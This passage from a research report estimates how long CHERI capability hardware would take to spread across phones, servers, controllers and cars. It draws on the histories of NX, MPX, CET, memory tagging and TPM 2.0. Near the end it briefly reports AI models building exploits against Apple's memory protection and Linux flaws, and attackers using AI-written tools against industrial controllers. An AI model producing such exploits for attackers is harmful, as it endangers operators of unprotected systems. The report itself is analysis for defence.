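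Other equipment can also be upgraded by replacing only part of it. Tesla has fitted newer driver-assistance computers to some cars already on the road. Surgeons usually replace the part of a pacemaker that contains the battery and electronics, leaving the existing wires in the heart. In Great Britain, many smart meters connect to the utility through a separate communications hub. Mobile companies plan to close their 2G and 3G networks by 2033, so installers will have to replace many hubs but can leave the meters in place. A capability processor in a new hub would protect the part most exposed to the network, but the meter would keep its ordinary processor.

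Repairs, by contrast, can delay replacement. Siemens (2025) offers a service that replaces worn parts in selected operator panels, industrial PCs and drives and restores them to full performance. This saves the owner money and avoids waste, but it may keep an old processor in use for several more years.

Planned mid-life upgrades could greatly shorten the wait for capability hardware. If a plant kept its controllers for 15 years but replaced their processor modules after eight, the new hardware could arrive seven years sooner. The maker would have to design a module for equipment it sold years earlier, and might prefer to sell a whole new system. These upgrades are more likely in large, expensive control systems than in small controllers such as the MicroLogix, which are simpler to replace entirely.

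### Low, central and high service lives

The table gives estimates of how long the average device of each kind keeps the same main processor. Some individual devices last much longer. The estimates for medical devices and routers are the least certain because they rest mostly on judgement about how owners behave.

| Equipment | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial controllers, relays and RTUs | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years | NIST's range for OT; the high figure assumes that plants keep controllers until spare parts run out, as in the S7-300 calculation |
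| Cars | 15 years | 18 years | 23 years | Vehicles in use divided by annual sales in the US (central) and the EU (high); the low figure allows for earlier scrapping |
| Smart meters | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | Utilities' usual plans and Enel's replacement programme; the low figure allows for early replacement |
| Medical devices | 7 years | 10 years | 15 years | Judgement from hospitals' budgets and makers' ability to repair old devices |
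| Home routers | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | Judgement, with the low figure for routers that internet providers replace |
| Business network equipment | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | Cisco's support period for the central figure; the high figure allows for use after support ends |

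## How long did earlier processor security features take to spread?

Earlier hardware security features took between two and seven years to go from a published design to default use in a major system, and most then took several more years to reach the majority of devices. Intel's MPX, which checked pointer bounds as CHERI does, was never widely adopted. CHERI requires larger changes to chips and software than any of these features did, so it will probably not spread faster.

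In the table, "first use by default" means that a major system used the feature for at least some software without the owner having to turn it on. For TPM 2.0, a separate security component, it means that Microsoft required it in new PCs.

| Feature | Design published | First product | First use by default | Publication to product | Product to default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory (NX) | 2000 | April 2003 | August 2004, Windows XP | About 3 years | 1.3 years | About 4 years |
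| Intel MPX | July 2013 | Late 2015 | Never | About 2 years | | |
| Intel CET | June 2016 | September 2020 | February 2023, part of the Linux kernel | 4.3 years | 2.4 years | 6.7 years |
| Arm pointer authentication | October 2016 | September 2018 | September 2018, iPhones | 1.9 years | None | 1.9 years |
| Arm memory tagging | September 2018 | October 2023, Pixel 8 | September 2025, iPhone 17 | 5.1 years | 1.9 years | 7 years |
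| TPM 2.0 | 2014 | By 2015 | July 2016, new Windows PCs | About 1 year | About 1 year | About 2 years |

### Non-executable memory

In the classic buffer overflow attack, the extra bytes contain the attacker's instructions, and the overwritten return address points to them. Non-executable memory (NX) stops this attack because the operating system marks the memory that holds data, and the processor does not run instructions from it.

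AMD made NX part of its 64-bit extension of x86, the architecture of most PCs and servers. It published an overview of the extension in 2000 and expected to sell the first chips at the end of 2001. It launched the first one, the Opteron server processor, on 22 April 2003, more than a year late (AMD, 2003).

Windows began to use NX in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP. Microsoft (2004) expected to send the update to about 100 million PCs within two months. The software spread much faster than the hardware. AMD had sold only millions of processors with the feature, and the first Intel PCs with it were due that autumn.

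By default, the update applied NX only to core Windows programs and to others whose makers opted in (Andersen and Abella, 2004, *Part 3*). Microsoft had reason to be careful, because programs that generate code while they run could crash if they put instructions in memory marked as data. NX also required 32-bit Windows to use a different memory mode, in which some drivers failed and some PCs would not start.

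Other software companies were slow to opt in. In July 2010, nearly six years after the Windows update, the security firm Secunia examined 16 popular Windows programs and found that half used neither NX nor a related protection that randomises memory addresses (Dark Reading, *Popular Windows Apps Reject Microsoft Security Features*, 2010). Secunia called the protections "usually trivial to implement" (quoted in The Register, 2010). A later Microsoft survey of 41 programs found that most used NX (Dark Reading, *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP*).

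In October 2012, Microsoft released Windows 8, which won't start on a processor without NX. By then, this requirement affected few customers. Microsoft's *PAE/NX/SSE2 Support Requirement Guide for Windows 8* mentions only a "small set" of people with very old processors, and estimates that 1% of Windows 7 systems had NX switched off by a wrong setting.

NX therefore took up to nine and a half years from the first chip to reach nearly all Windows PCs. Adding the time until nearly all new PCs had NX (R, roughly three years) to the time PCs stayed in use (T, roughly six years) gives a similar total of about nine years.

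### Why MPX failed

Intel's Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) had nearly the same purpose as CHERI's bounds checks. The compiler added instructions that recorded where a buffer began and ended, then checked each address against those limits before the program used it.

MPX was slow mainly because it stored bounds in a table separate from the pointers, which stayed at 64 bits. The processor had only four registers for bounds, so a program using more than four pointers at once had to keep the other bounds in memory. To find them, the processor used the pointer's location to look up a directory entry, followed that entry to a second table, and read the bounds there. A CHERI processor doesn't need this search because it loads the bounds together with the address.

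*Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2017) tested MPX on 38 benchmark programs and three widely used servers. The benchmark programs ran about 50% slower on average and used about twice as much memory. Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, went from using 73 MB to 352 MB. Oleksenko and colleagues say users will accept a slowdown of at most 10–20%.

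They also found problems that faster chips would not have solved:

- **Old libraries** left gaps. MPX let protected programs use unprotected libraries, but treated any pointer from such a library as having no limits. One video encoder obtained all its memory through a function that MPX did not recognise, so the whole program ran without protection.
- **Programs with several threads**, or tasks running at once, could raise false alarms or miss real errors. One thread could change a pointer while another was between loading the pointer and loading its bounds.
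- **Source code** often needed work. Between 8% and 13% of the programs did not run correctly without substantial changes, and another 18% needed small fixes.
- **Uses after free** went undetected, because MPX checked only the place of an access.

The GCC compiler's default MPX settings also gave weak protection. In one test, 64 attacks worked on a program built without MPX, and 41 of them still worked when GCC built it with the default MPX settings. Changing two of the settings stopped all 64.

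Few developers had a reason to accept these drawbacks. When Hansen (2019), an Intel engineer, proposed removing MPX from Linux, he wrote that Linux was the only mainstream operating system that had ever supported it widely. GCC's developers had dropped MPX after supporting it for only about four years, and Hansen judged that keeping it in Linux was no longer worth the maintenance. Hansen (2020) completed the removal the following January. Intel had already left MPX out of newer processors.

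Intel sold PC processors with MPX for several years, so many PCs had the hardware, but probably almost none used it to protect everyday software. A forecast that counts only CHERI chips could likewise overstate how many systems are protected.

CHERI also avoids the problem with threads, because the processor moves a pointer and its bounds as one unit. Unlike with MPX, developers can't link an old library into a pure-capability program. This restriction closes the gap that left the video encoder unprotected, but it makes partial adoption harder.

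### Two defences against reused code

After NX stopped attackers from running their own instructions, they began to reuse instructions already in the program. An attacker who controls a return address can make the processor run one useful fragment of existing code after another.

Intel and Arm published defences against this within four months of each other in 2016. Intel's Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) keeps a second copy of each return address in a protected area called a shadow stack. When a function ends, the processor compares the two copies and stops the program if they differ. CET also limits certain jumps to places the compiler has marked. Arm's pointer authentication adds a short signature, made with a secret key, to the unused upper bits of an address, and the processor checks the signature before the program uses the address.

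CET took much longer to reach users. Ducklin's *Intel announces exploit busting features in its next processor chips* dates version 1.0 of the specification to June 2016. Garrison's *Intel CET Answers Call to Protect Against Common Malware Threats* announced that CET would first appear in Intel's Tiger Lake laptop processors, which went on sale in September 2020. Server processors with CET came later.

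Operating systems still use only parts of Intel's CET. According to *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* (Mhassni, 2026), Linux uses the shadow stack only for applications and checks jumps only in the kernel. Windows supports the shadow stack for both but relies on a software method for jumps. Some Linux kernel modules also need rebuilding before they work with the jump checks. To show that CET could stop a published attack on the FreeBSD kernel, Intel's engineers first had to write experimental patches to make the kernel use it.

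There is no public figure for the share of PCs with CET. Manufacturers have shipped well over a billion PCs since the start of 2021, and most new Intel and AMD models now support at least the shadow stack, so more than half of the PCs in use probably have the hardware. The share that uses it fully must be much lower.

Apple introduced pointer authentication in the iPhones of September 2018 and used it in its own software from the start. It stopped selling new iPhones without the feature in April 2020, when it discontinued the iPhone 8. The ramp (R) for iPhones was only 19 months, and nearly all iPhones in use today should have the feature. Android phones and Arm servers got it later, and there seems to be no reliable count of how many have it.

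Even Apple was slower with software it did not write. For years, it did not let other developers release apps that used pointer authentication, largely because it wanted to be free to change the binary interface. A binary interface is the set of rules that lets separately compiled code work together, such as how one function passes a pointer to another.

### Memory tagging, from Arm to Apple

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives each 16-byte block of memory one of 16 tags and stores a matching tag in the unused upper bits of pointers to that block. Suppose a 16-byte buffer has tag 3 and the next block has tag 9. If a program copies a 20-byte name into the buffer, the seventeenth byte goes into the next block, but the pointer still has tag 3, so the processor reports an error.

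If the system picks tags at random, an old pointer has a one in 16 chance of matching the tag on whatever now occupies its memory, and the check then misses the error. An attacker who learns the tags can evade the check more often.

Tagging leaves pointers the same length, so a new memory allocator can protect much of an existing program's heap without recompilation. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* reports a slowdown of about 10% for tagging and 20–60% for CHERI, though only the CHERI tests ran on a prototype.

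Tagging still spread slowly. Arm announced it in September 2018 and included it in processor cores it introduced in 2021. Google's Pixel 8, released in October 2023, was the first widely sold phone whose users could turn it on, but Google left it off by default. Google later offered tagging to people in its programme for users at high risk of attack. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) notes that GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android for Pixel phones, was using similar protection before Apple.

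Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains why Apple did not adopt Arm's first version of memory tagging. The hardware did not check access to untagged memory, which includes a program's global variables. In one mode, it also reported errors only after a delay, which gave an attacker time to act. Apple worked with Arm on a stronger specification, which Arm released in 2022, and then designed its own chips and operating system around it.

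Apple announced Memory Integrity Enforcement on 9 September 2025, according to Privacy Guides' *Memory Integrity Enforcement Changes the Game on iOS* (2025). It is always on in every iPhone 17 and the iPhone Air, and protects the kernel and more than 70 system processes. To limit the slowdown, Apple uses tags only for small blocks of memory and protects larger ones through its allocators. Apple also devoted chip area, processor speed and memory to the feature. Older iPhones lack the hardware for memory tagging and can't get it through an update.

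Apple ships about 250 million iPhones a year. Even if every iPhone sold since September 2025 had memory tagging, that would be roughly 300 million phones, or about 5% of the six billion in use. Few other phones use tagging by default, so the worldwide share is probably no more than about 5% after eight years.

PCs are further behind. Intel and AMD announced a memory-tagging feature for x86 in October 2025, and Mhassni expected the full specification later in 2026. If the gap between the specification and the first chip is as long as it was for CET, the chip will arrive in early 2031. Neither company has announced a CHERI processor, which would be a bigger project, so the end of 2031 looks optimistic for an x86 server with CHERI.

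### What the exploit against Apple's protection implies

In May 2026, the security company Calif reported that its researchers had worked with an AI model to build an exploit that succeeded on a Mac with Apple's protection switched on.

The report does not show that the same method would work against CHERI. That depends on how the exploit got past the protection, and Calif withheld the technical details until Apple had fixed the flaws.

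An attack that relied on learning or guessing tags would have no direct equivalent on CHERI. A capability contains no secret, so an attacker who knows everything in it still can't forge a copy. Repeated attempts don't help either, because an out-of-bounds access fails every time.

But the exploit may have avoided the tag checks. Apple acknowledges that its protection can miss some bugs, such as an overflow within a single block of memory. By default, CHERI also misses overflows within a single object. Other attacks misuse memory that the program is allowed to access, for example by changing a value that records a user's privileges. CHERI can't stop such an attack if the program reaches the value through a valid capability with the right permissions.

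CHERI's checks also depend on the chip and the software being correct. If a kernel bug gave a program a capability that covered too much memory, the processor would let the program access memory it shouldn't. CHERI doesn't rely on secrets, which removes one route for an attacker, but attackers could still exploit bugs of this kind, and AI could help find them.

### TPM 2.0 and the Windows 11 deadline

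A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) stores encryption keys and records which software started the computer. It can be a separate chip or part of the main processor's firmware. Microsoft's attempt to make TPM 2.0 universal is the best recent example of a deadline for PC hardware, although TPMs don't stop memory-safety bugs.

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, published the TPM 2.0 specification in 2014. Microsoft required TPM 2.0 in new Windows 10 PCs from July 2016 and made it a condition for installing Windows 11 in October 2021. Around that time, five years after the rule for new PCs, the software company Lansweeper checked business workstations and found that about 53% had a working TPM 2.0. The rest either lacked it or had it switched off.

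Microsoft then gave owners a stronger reason to upgrade by ending free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025. StatCounter, which measures visits to websites, put Windows 11 at about 55% of Windows use that month and Windows 10 at about 42%. By December the figures were roughly 51% and 45%. Few people probably went back to Windows 10, so the change is probably measurement noise.

Dell's chief operating officer, Jeff Clarke, gave a more useful estimate in November 2025. He said that of about 1.5 billion PCs in use, around 500 million could not run Windows 11 and another 500 million could but had not been upgraded. Windows 11 requires a TPM 2.0, but it also excludes many older processors, so some of the PCs that could not run it had a TPM 2.0 too. At least two-thirds of PCs therefore had one, more than nine years after Microsoft's rule for new machines.

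Not everyone acted on the deadline, and Microsoft weakened it by offering consumers another year of security updates. Such a deadline also influences only owners who care about updates. A plant operator that has left a known flaw unfixed for seven years is unlikely to replace its controllers just because updates are ending.

### What made some features spread faster

CET and pointer authentication are the clearest comparison, because they address much the same attack and their designers published them in the same year. Apple used pointer authentication by default less than two years later, while CET took nearly seven years to reach even partial default use. Apple designed the chip, the phone and the operating system, so it could schedule all three together. Intel had to wait for Microsoft, the Linux developers and many software companies, none of which could gain much from CET until enough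 customers had the chips.

| Feature | One company controlled the chip and the system | Most old programs worked without recompilation | Low running cost | Deadline or requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NX | No | Yes | Yes | Windows 8, 2012 |
| MPX | No | No | No | None |
| CET | No | Only with partial protection | Yes | None |
| Pointer authentication | Yes, at Apple | Only without protection | Yes | None |
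| Memory tagging | Yes, at Apple | Yes, for much of the heap | Moderate | None |
| TPM 2.0 | No | Yes | Yes | New PCs in 2016, Windows 11 in 2021 |

Apple designs both its chips and its operating systems, but it still took seven years to turn on memory tagging after Arm announced it, because the first design was too weak and a fast version needed new chips. The work needed to make a feature strong and fast enough therefore seems to determine how soon even a company with that much control can adopt it.

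NX shows how much easier adoption is without recompilation. Microsoft could turn it on for old programs by changing a setting, and most of them kept working. Even so, Windows 8 had to require NX to deal with the last few machines that lacked it. Requirements seem to work best late, once most new products already have the hardware. Requiring NX in 2004 would have excluded nearly all of Microsoft's customers.

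### Where CHERI requires more

Like NX, CHERI lets old programs keep running on new chips, but NX could also protect many of them without recompilation. CHERI needs support from compilers and operating systems, as CET and pointer authentication do, but those two features leave pointers at 64 bits, so old and new libraries can still work together.

CHERI and Arm's memory tagging both attach extra information to memory. Arm's tags use four bits for every 16 bytes, or 3.1% of memory, compared with 0.8% for CHERI's. But CHERI must also carry its tags through the registers and caches, and its pointers are twice as long as ordinary ones.

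Longer pointers change the layout of data and the way functions exchange it, so pure-capability code needs a new binary interface. None of the six features in the table broke compatibility so completely. The nearest precedent is the move from 32-bit to 64-bit PCs, which also doubled the size of every pointer and required a second set of libraries.

The move to 64-bit computing began with the same Opteron chip in April 2003. In July 2010, Microsoft reported that 46% of PCs running Windows 7, then its newest version, used the 64-bit edition. Microsoft did not stop offering a 32-bit edition until Windows 11 in 2021. Apple again moved faster. It released its first 64-bit iPhone in September 2013 and dropped support for 32-bit apps four years later.

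Buyers of 64-bit PCs could use more than 4 GB of memory, a benefit they could see. CHERI takes up some of a computer's memory, and buyers are less likely to notice the attacks it prevents. Developers have better tools than they did in 2003, and AI can do much of the code editing, but the commercial case for CHERI is weaker than it was for 64-bit PCs.

These histories suggest a ramp of about two years if one company controls both the chip and the system, as with pointer authentication on iPhones. For a market with several chip makers, five years is a reasonable central estimate. NX probably took about three, but it cost little and needed few software changes. Memory tagging is spreading more slowly. Three years after the Pixel 8, few models other than iPhones use tagging by default, and iPhones make up less than a quarter of new phones. If no large buyer or regulator requires CHERI, the ramp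 could last ten years or, as with MPX, never finish.

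## How many years would it take to protect most fielded systems?

Half of the phones and servers in use could have capability chips by 2037 or 2038, half of industrial controllers by about 2044 and half of cars by about 2047. Reaching 90% would take roughly three more years for phones and servers, and seven or eight more for controllers and cars. These central estimates were calculated for this report, because nobody appears to have published a forecast for the installed base. They count every device with a capability chip, whether or not its software has been rebuilt to use it. If owners ran rebuilt software on 70% of those devices, protecting half of all devices would take one to four years longer.

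### How the calculation works

The calculation combines the lead time (L), the ramp (R) and the service life (T). It assumes that makers ship the same number of devices every year and that every device lasts exactly T years. It also assumes that the share of new devices with capability hardware rises in a straight line, from zero at first shipment to 100% after R years.

The devices in use at any moment are then those sold in the past T years. The equipped share is the fraction of these devices that have capability hardware, whatever software they run. It equals the average share of capability devices in sales over those T years.

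Suppose a company has 600 servers and keeps each one for six years, so it buys 100 a year. In the first year of the four-year ramp, the capability share of its purchases rises from zero to 25% and averages 12.5%, so the company gets 12 or 13 capability servers. In the second year the share rises from 25% to 50%, which adds 37 or 38 more and brings the total to 50.

| Years since first shipment | Capability servers | Equipped share |
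|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 8% |
| 4 | 200 | 33% |
| 5 | 300 | 50% |
| 6 | 400 | 67% |
| 8 | 550 | 92% |
| 10 | 600 | 100% |

The same reasoning gives a formula for any R and T, provided the ramp is no longer than the service life. Let t be the number of years since first shipment.

Until the ramp ends, systems sold since first shipment make up t/T of the installed base. The share of new sales with capability hardware has risen from zero to t/R over that time, averaging t/(2R). The equipped share of the installed base is therefore t/T × t/(2R) = t²/(2RT).

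Between year R and year T, every new device has the hardware. By year t in this period, the ramp has contributed the equivalent of R/2 full years of sales of equipped devices, and the years since have contributed t − R. The total is t − R/2 years of sales out of T, so the equipped share is (t − R/2)/T.

After year T, owners begin to retire devices they bought during the ramp, some of which already have the hardware, so it is easier to count the ordinary devices that remain. These were bought in the last R + T − t years of the ramp, when the ordinary share of sales fell from (R + T − t)/R to zero. They make up (R + T − t)²/(2RT) of the installed base. The equipped share is the remainder, which reaches 100% in year T + R.

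If the ramp lasts R years and the service life is T years, the equipped share always reaches half after (R + T)/2 years. It reaches 90% after R + T − √(0.2RT) years, provided that neither R nor T is more than five times the other.

By this estimate, half of the six-year servers in use would be protected after 5.0 years and 90% after 7.8 years. For phones that last four years, with the same four-year ramp, half would be protected after 4.0 years and 90% after 6.2 years.

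Military equipment would take much longer to protect. A fighter jet may serve for 30 to 40 years, and DSIT notes that owners often replace its computers during that time. If a jet serves 40 years and its computers are replaced once, halfway through, each computer serves 20 years (T = 20). With a ten-year ramp, half of such computers would have capability hardware 15.0 years after first shipment, and 90% after 23.7 years. With a five-year lead time before first shipment, the halfway point would be 20 years from now, at the end of 2046.

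### The assumptions for each kind of device

The table gives low, central and high values in years. Lead times run from the end of 2026.

| Equipment | Lead time (L) | Ramp (R) | Service life (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud servers | 5 / 6 / 9 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 5 / 6 / 8 |
| Company and public-sector servers | 5 / 6 / 9 | 3 / 5 / 10 | 5 / 7 / 10 |
| Phones | 5 / 6 / 9 | 2 / 5 / 10 | 4 / 5 / 7 |
| Home routers | 3 / 5 / 8 | 3 / 5 / 10 | 3 / 5 / 8 |
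| Business network equipment | 5 / 6 / 9 | 3 / 5 / 10 | 5 / 7 / 12 |
| Medical devices | 5 / 7 / 11 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 7 / 10 / 15 |
| Smart meters | 3 / 5 / 8 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10 / 15 / 20 |
| Industrial controllers | 3 / 5 / 8 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 10 / 15 / 25 |
| Cars | 5 / 7 / 11 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 15 / 18 / 23 |

The service lives are the estimates given earlier. The lead times for phones and cars are based on DSIT's ranges, and servers have the same lead times as phones. The high values include three extra years because DSIT warned in 2024 that many companies might not have started work on CHERI, so their lead times might not have begun. Medical devices have the same lead times as cars because both must meet strict safety standards.

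The low estimate of the lead time for controllers and meters is based on a UK government programme run by PA Consulting. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) describes a plan to make four CHERI products nearly ready for deployment, apparently by March 2030. One is a load controller, which adjusts how much electricity equipment uses, and another monitors and controls local power networks. The chip company EnSilica is also receiving public money to develop a production-ready CHERI microcontroller for vehicles and industrial automation, according to UKRI's *£21 million backing for technology to stop cyberattackers*. Five years is a safer central figure, because a product that passes its trials still has to go into production and win customers.

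The low estimate for the ramp is two years where one company can control both the chip and the system. For other servers and network equipment it is three years, about as long as NX took. For long-lived equipment, the central estimate is ten years because makers keep selling the same designs for so long.

### The calendar dates

Each date below is the year in which the equipped share reaches the level shown.

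| Equipment | Half, low | Half, central | Half, high | 90%, low | 90%, central | 90%, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home routers | 2032 | 2036 | 2043 | 2034 | 2039 | 2048 |
| Phones | 2034 | 2037 | 2044 | 2036 | 2040 | 2049 |
| Cloud servers | 2035 | 2038 | 2044 | 2037 | 2041 | 2049 |
| Company and public-sector servers | 2035 | 2038 | 2045 | 2038 | 2042 | 2051 |
| Business network equipment | 2035 | 2038 | 2046 | 2038 | 2042 | 2053 |
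| Medical devices | 2037 | 2043 | 2052 | 2041 | 2049 | 2061 |
| Smart meters | 2037 | 2044 | 2052 | 2041 | 2051 | 2062 |
| Industrial controllers | 2037 | 2044 | 2054 | 2041 | 2051 | 2066 |
| Cars | 2041 | 2047 | 2056 | 2048 | 2055 | 2067 |

The early dates require that makers commit now, the ramp is short and owners replace equipment early. The late dates require a late commitment, a long ramp and late replacement. Either combination is unlikely, although a late commitment and a long ramp could easily occur together, since weak demand would cause both.

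Industrial controllers have a shorter central lead time than phones, yet they reach the halfway point seven years later. This is awkward for the technology's supporters, since the CHERI Alliance lists embedded systems, telecoms, critical infrastructure and defence among the best near-term opportunities, partly because their products have long support lives. A long life strengthens the case for buying a safer chip, but it also delays the replacement of existing equipment.

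### Adding the software

The simplest estimate of the protected share is the equipped share multiplied by the fraction of capability devices that run rebuilt software. In the fighter jet example, if that fraction is 70%, half of all the computers are protected after 19.3 years instead of 15.0. At that fraction, the protected share can never pass 70%.

The next table applies different fractions to the central case. It shows when half of all devices would have both the hardware and the software.

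| Equipment | All rebuilt | 90% rebuilt | 70% rebuilt | 50% rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 2037 | 2038 | 2039 | 2042 |
| Cloud servers | 2038 | 2038 | 2039 | 2043 |
| Industrial controllers | 2044 | 2045 | 2047 | 2056 |
| Cars | 2047 | 2048 | 2051 | 2061 |

If owners run rebuilt software on only 50% of capability devices, the protected share won't reach half until the last ordinary device retires, and it will never reach half if they run it on fewer.

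The fraction will probably differ by type of device. Chisnall says in *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI* that embedded developers treat recompiling all their code as routine, while phones and servers have to keep running gigabytes of existing programs. Chisnall co-founded SCI, which sells to embedded developers, but the contrast is real. This suggests the fraction will be high for new embedded products. Safety-certified controllers could be an exception, because their makers have a reason to keep the old compiled program.

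Many phones could still get rebuilt software, because a few companies control their operating systems and can update them remotely. An update could quickly protect a phone that was sold with a capability chip before its software was ready. Early capability chips are therefore useful even if they run old programs at first. The fraction running rebuilt programs matters around the halfway date, a decade or more from now. The supply of rebuilt code is growing quickly. *Recent updates on CHERI and the CHERI Research Centre (CRC)* (Watson, 2025) reports that memory-safe C and C++ for CHERI grew from about 5 million lines to more than 250 million during the UK's Digital Security by Design programme.

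### Which delay matters most?

Half of devices are equipped after L + R/2 + T/2 years, where L is the lead time, R the ramp and T the service life. Cutting a year from the lead time brings that date forward by a year, but cutting one from the ramp or the service life brings it forward by only six months. The table divides the central estimate of the wait into these three parts. Its last column shows how far the halfway date moves when each input alone goes from its low value to its high one, as a measure of which input is most uncertain.

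| Equipment | L | R/2 | T/2 | Total wait | Largest uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home routers | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 years | L (5 years) |
| Phones | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11 years | L and R (4 years each) |
| Cloud servers | 6 | 2.5 | 3 | 11.5 years | L and R (4 years each) |
| Company and public-sector servers | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12 years | L (4 years) |
| Business network equipment | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12 years | L (4 years) |
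| Medical devices | 7 | 5 | 5 | 17 years | L (6 years) |
| Smart meters | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 17.5 years | L, R and T (5 years each) |
| Industrial controllers | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 17.5 years | T (7.5 years) |
| Cars | 7 | 5 | 9 | 21 years | L (6 years) |

For phones, servers and network equipment, lead time makes up about half of the wait, so the date when most are protected depends mainly on when a large chip company commits to capability hardware. For controllers, meters and cars, service life makes up the largest part of the wait. If controllers with capability hardware went on sale tomorrow, they would not make up half of those in use until 2039.

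Service life matters more for the 90% date. In the central case for controllers, an extra year of service life delays that date by about ten months, and an extra year of ramp delays it by about nine.

Weak demand could lengthen the rollout in phones and servers to close to ten years. Watson thinks the obstacle is now incentives rather than technology. Watson says opponents often argue that even 2–5% more overhead across data centres, for instance in memory traffic, would use too much energy, but doubts this.

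### Where the model is too simple

Devices of the same kind do not all last exactly T years. At the opposite extreme from a fixed lifetime, every device would have the same chance of retiring each year, 1/T, whatever its age. If all new devices also have the hardware from the start, the number of ordinary devices falls each year in proportion to the number left. This is exponential decay, so after t years e^(−t/T) of the installed base is still ordinary and 1 − e^(−t/T) is equipped.

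The table compares the two extremes with a middle case, in which lives are spread evenly between five and 25 years. All three cases have an average life of 15 years and an immediate ramp.

| How long devices last | Half equipped | 90% equipped | Still ordinary after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 15 years | 7.5 years | 13.5 years | None |
| Evenly spread from 5 to 25 years | 7.7 years | 17.3 years | 17% |
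| Same chance of retiring every year | 10.4 years | 34.5 years | 37% |

The middle case is the most realistic because a two-year-old controller is much less likely to be retired than a 20-year-old one. It barely changes the halfway date but delays the 90% date by almost four years. So the 90% dates for controllers, meters and cars are probably several years too early, and a small number of ordinary devices will remain in use long after that.

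Growth in a fleet raises the share of devices that are protected. If a company with 1,000 ordinary devices adds 500 capability ones without replacing any, a third of its devices are equipped. If devices last 15 years and all new ones have capability hardware from the start, sales growth of 5% a year would cut the time until half are equipped from 7.5 years to about six. This could matter for cloud servers, which companies are adding quickly. But growth doesn't reduce the number of unprotected machines, which is what matters to an attacker looking for one.

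**Some owners replace everything at once.** Suppose two utilities each renew all their meters every 15 years, one in 2030 and the other in 2033. If the first capability meters ship at the end of 2031, the second utility could have them everywhere in 2033, while the first would wait until 2045. The formula gives a reasonable average across many owners but can be wrong by more than a decade for a single owner. Ravishankar reports that adoption in the UK programme moves fastest when companies can aim for a known date, such as a planned equipment replacement, a purchase or a new regulation.

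**Adoption may stall.** The model assumes all new devices eventually have capability hardware, but only some chip families may get it. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm SHD Group that RISC-V's market penetration will rise from 2.5% in 2021 to 33.7% in 2031. If every RISC-V chip had CHERI and no other chip did, the equipped share would level off at about a third. The level would vary by device and would probably be lower for servers and phones, where other architectures dominate.

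A less severe limit is also possible. DSIT estimates that winning over any two of Microsoft, Apple and Google would open up roughly 60% of the mobile market. If capability phones levelled off at 60% of sales after the five-year ramp in the central case, half of phones in use would have the hardware in 2040 instead of 2037. If only 70% of those phones ran rebuilt software, no more than 42% of phones in use would ever be protected.

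Adoption can also reverse, as it did when Intel removed MPX from later processors. No value of R represents that outcome, so all the dates depend on makers continuing to include the hardware once they start.

### Why counting devices misstates the risk

A waterworks may have ten controllers, and an attacker may need to take over only one to do damage. If each controller independently has a 90% chance of being protected, the chance that all ten are protected is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An industry that had protected 90% of its controllers would then have at least one unprotected controller at nearly two-thirds of such sites.

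About 93% of controllers must have the hardware before half of all ten-controller sites are fully equipped. In the central case, that happens in 2052, eight years after half of the controllers have it.

Assuming that controllers are replaced independently is pessimistic, because a plant often buys its controllers together. A new plant may have capability controllers throughout while an older one has none. If every site replaced all its controllers at once, 90% of sites would be protected when 90% of controllers had been replaced. The real share of protected sites should lie between 35% and 90%, and it will be closer to 35% where plants replace a few controllers each year.

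Counting devices can also understate protection. If all outside traffic to ten old controllers passes through one protected gateway, only one device in 11 has capability hardware, but an attacker on the internet has to get past the gateway to reach any of the controllers. UKRI is funding a CHERI gateway of this kind for older industrial equipment. Devices also differ in importance, since a flaw in the controller for a town's main pumping station can do far more harm than one in the controller for a car park barrier.

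### How the dates compare with published estimates

Published estimates don't cover how long it would take to protect most fielded systems. DSIT's lead times end when the first products appear. DSIT also projected economic output up to 2035 for the sectors that might use CHERI, but not how many of their devices would have it. The CHERI Alliance intends to repeat its market assessment, and later editions could show whether the lead times and ramps used here are about right.

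In November 2025, Watson set a goal of universal adoption of strong memory safety "over a 30-year timeline", or by about 2055. This is the closest comparison to the model's central case, in which the last ordinary phones retire in 2042, the last controllers in 2056 and the last cars in 2061. The similar timescales support the model only loosely, because Watson's goal is not a forecast and could be met with any suitable technology, including memory-safe programming languages.

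Memory-safe languages could protect some devices sooner than capability hardware, because new software can run on old chips. But rewriting all existing code in them would be no faster. In 2024, Watson and colleagues called a complete rewrite "nearly infinitely expensive" and judged that it would take at least 30 years.

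## How fast is AI making vulnerabilities cheaper to find, and how does that compare?

AI has made software flaws much cheaper to find and exploit, and most of the change happened within months. In March 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic still considered their model far better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In April, a new model turned known Linux flaws into working attacks in less than a day, for under $2,000 each. By August, attackers were using AI-written tools against industrial controllers.

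By the central estimates, capability hardware, by contrast, would take at least ten years to reach half the devices of any kind considered here. The exposure window is the period in which attackers can find and exploit flaws cheaply while systems in use remain unpatched or unprotected. For equipment that rarely gets patches, this window could last until the equipment is retired.

### What Mythos Preview found

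Anthropic announced the new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose language model, but it was so good at attacking software that Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers.

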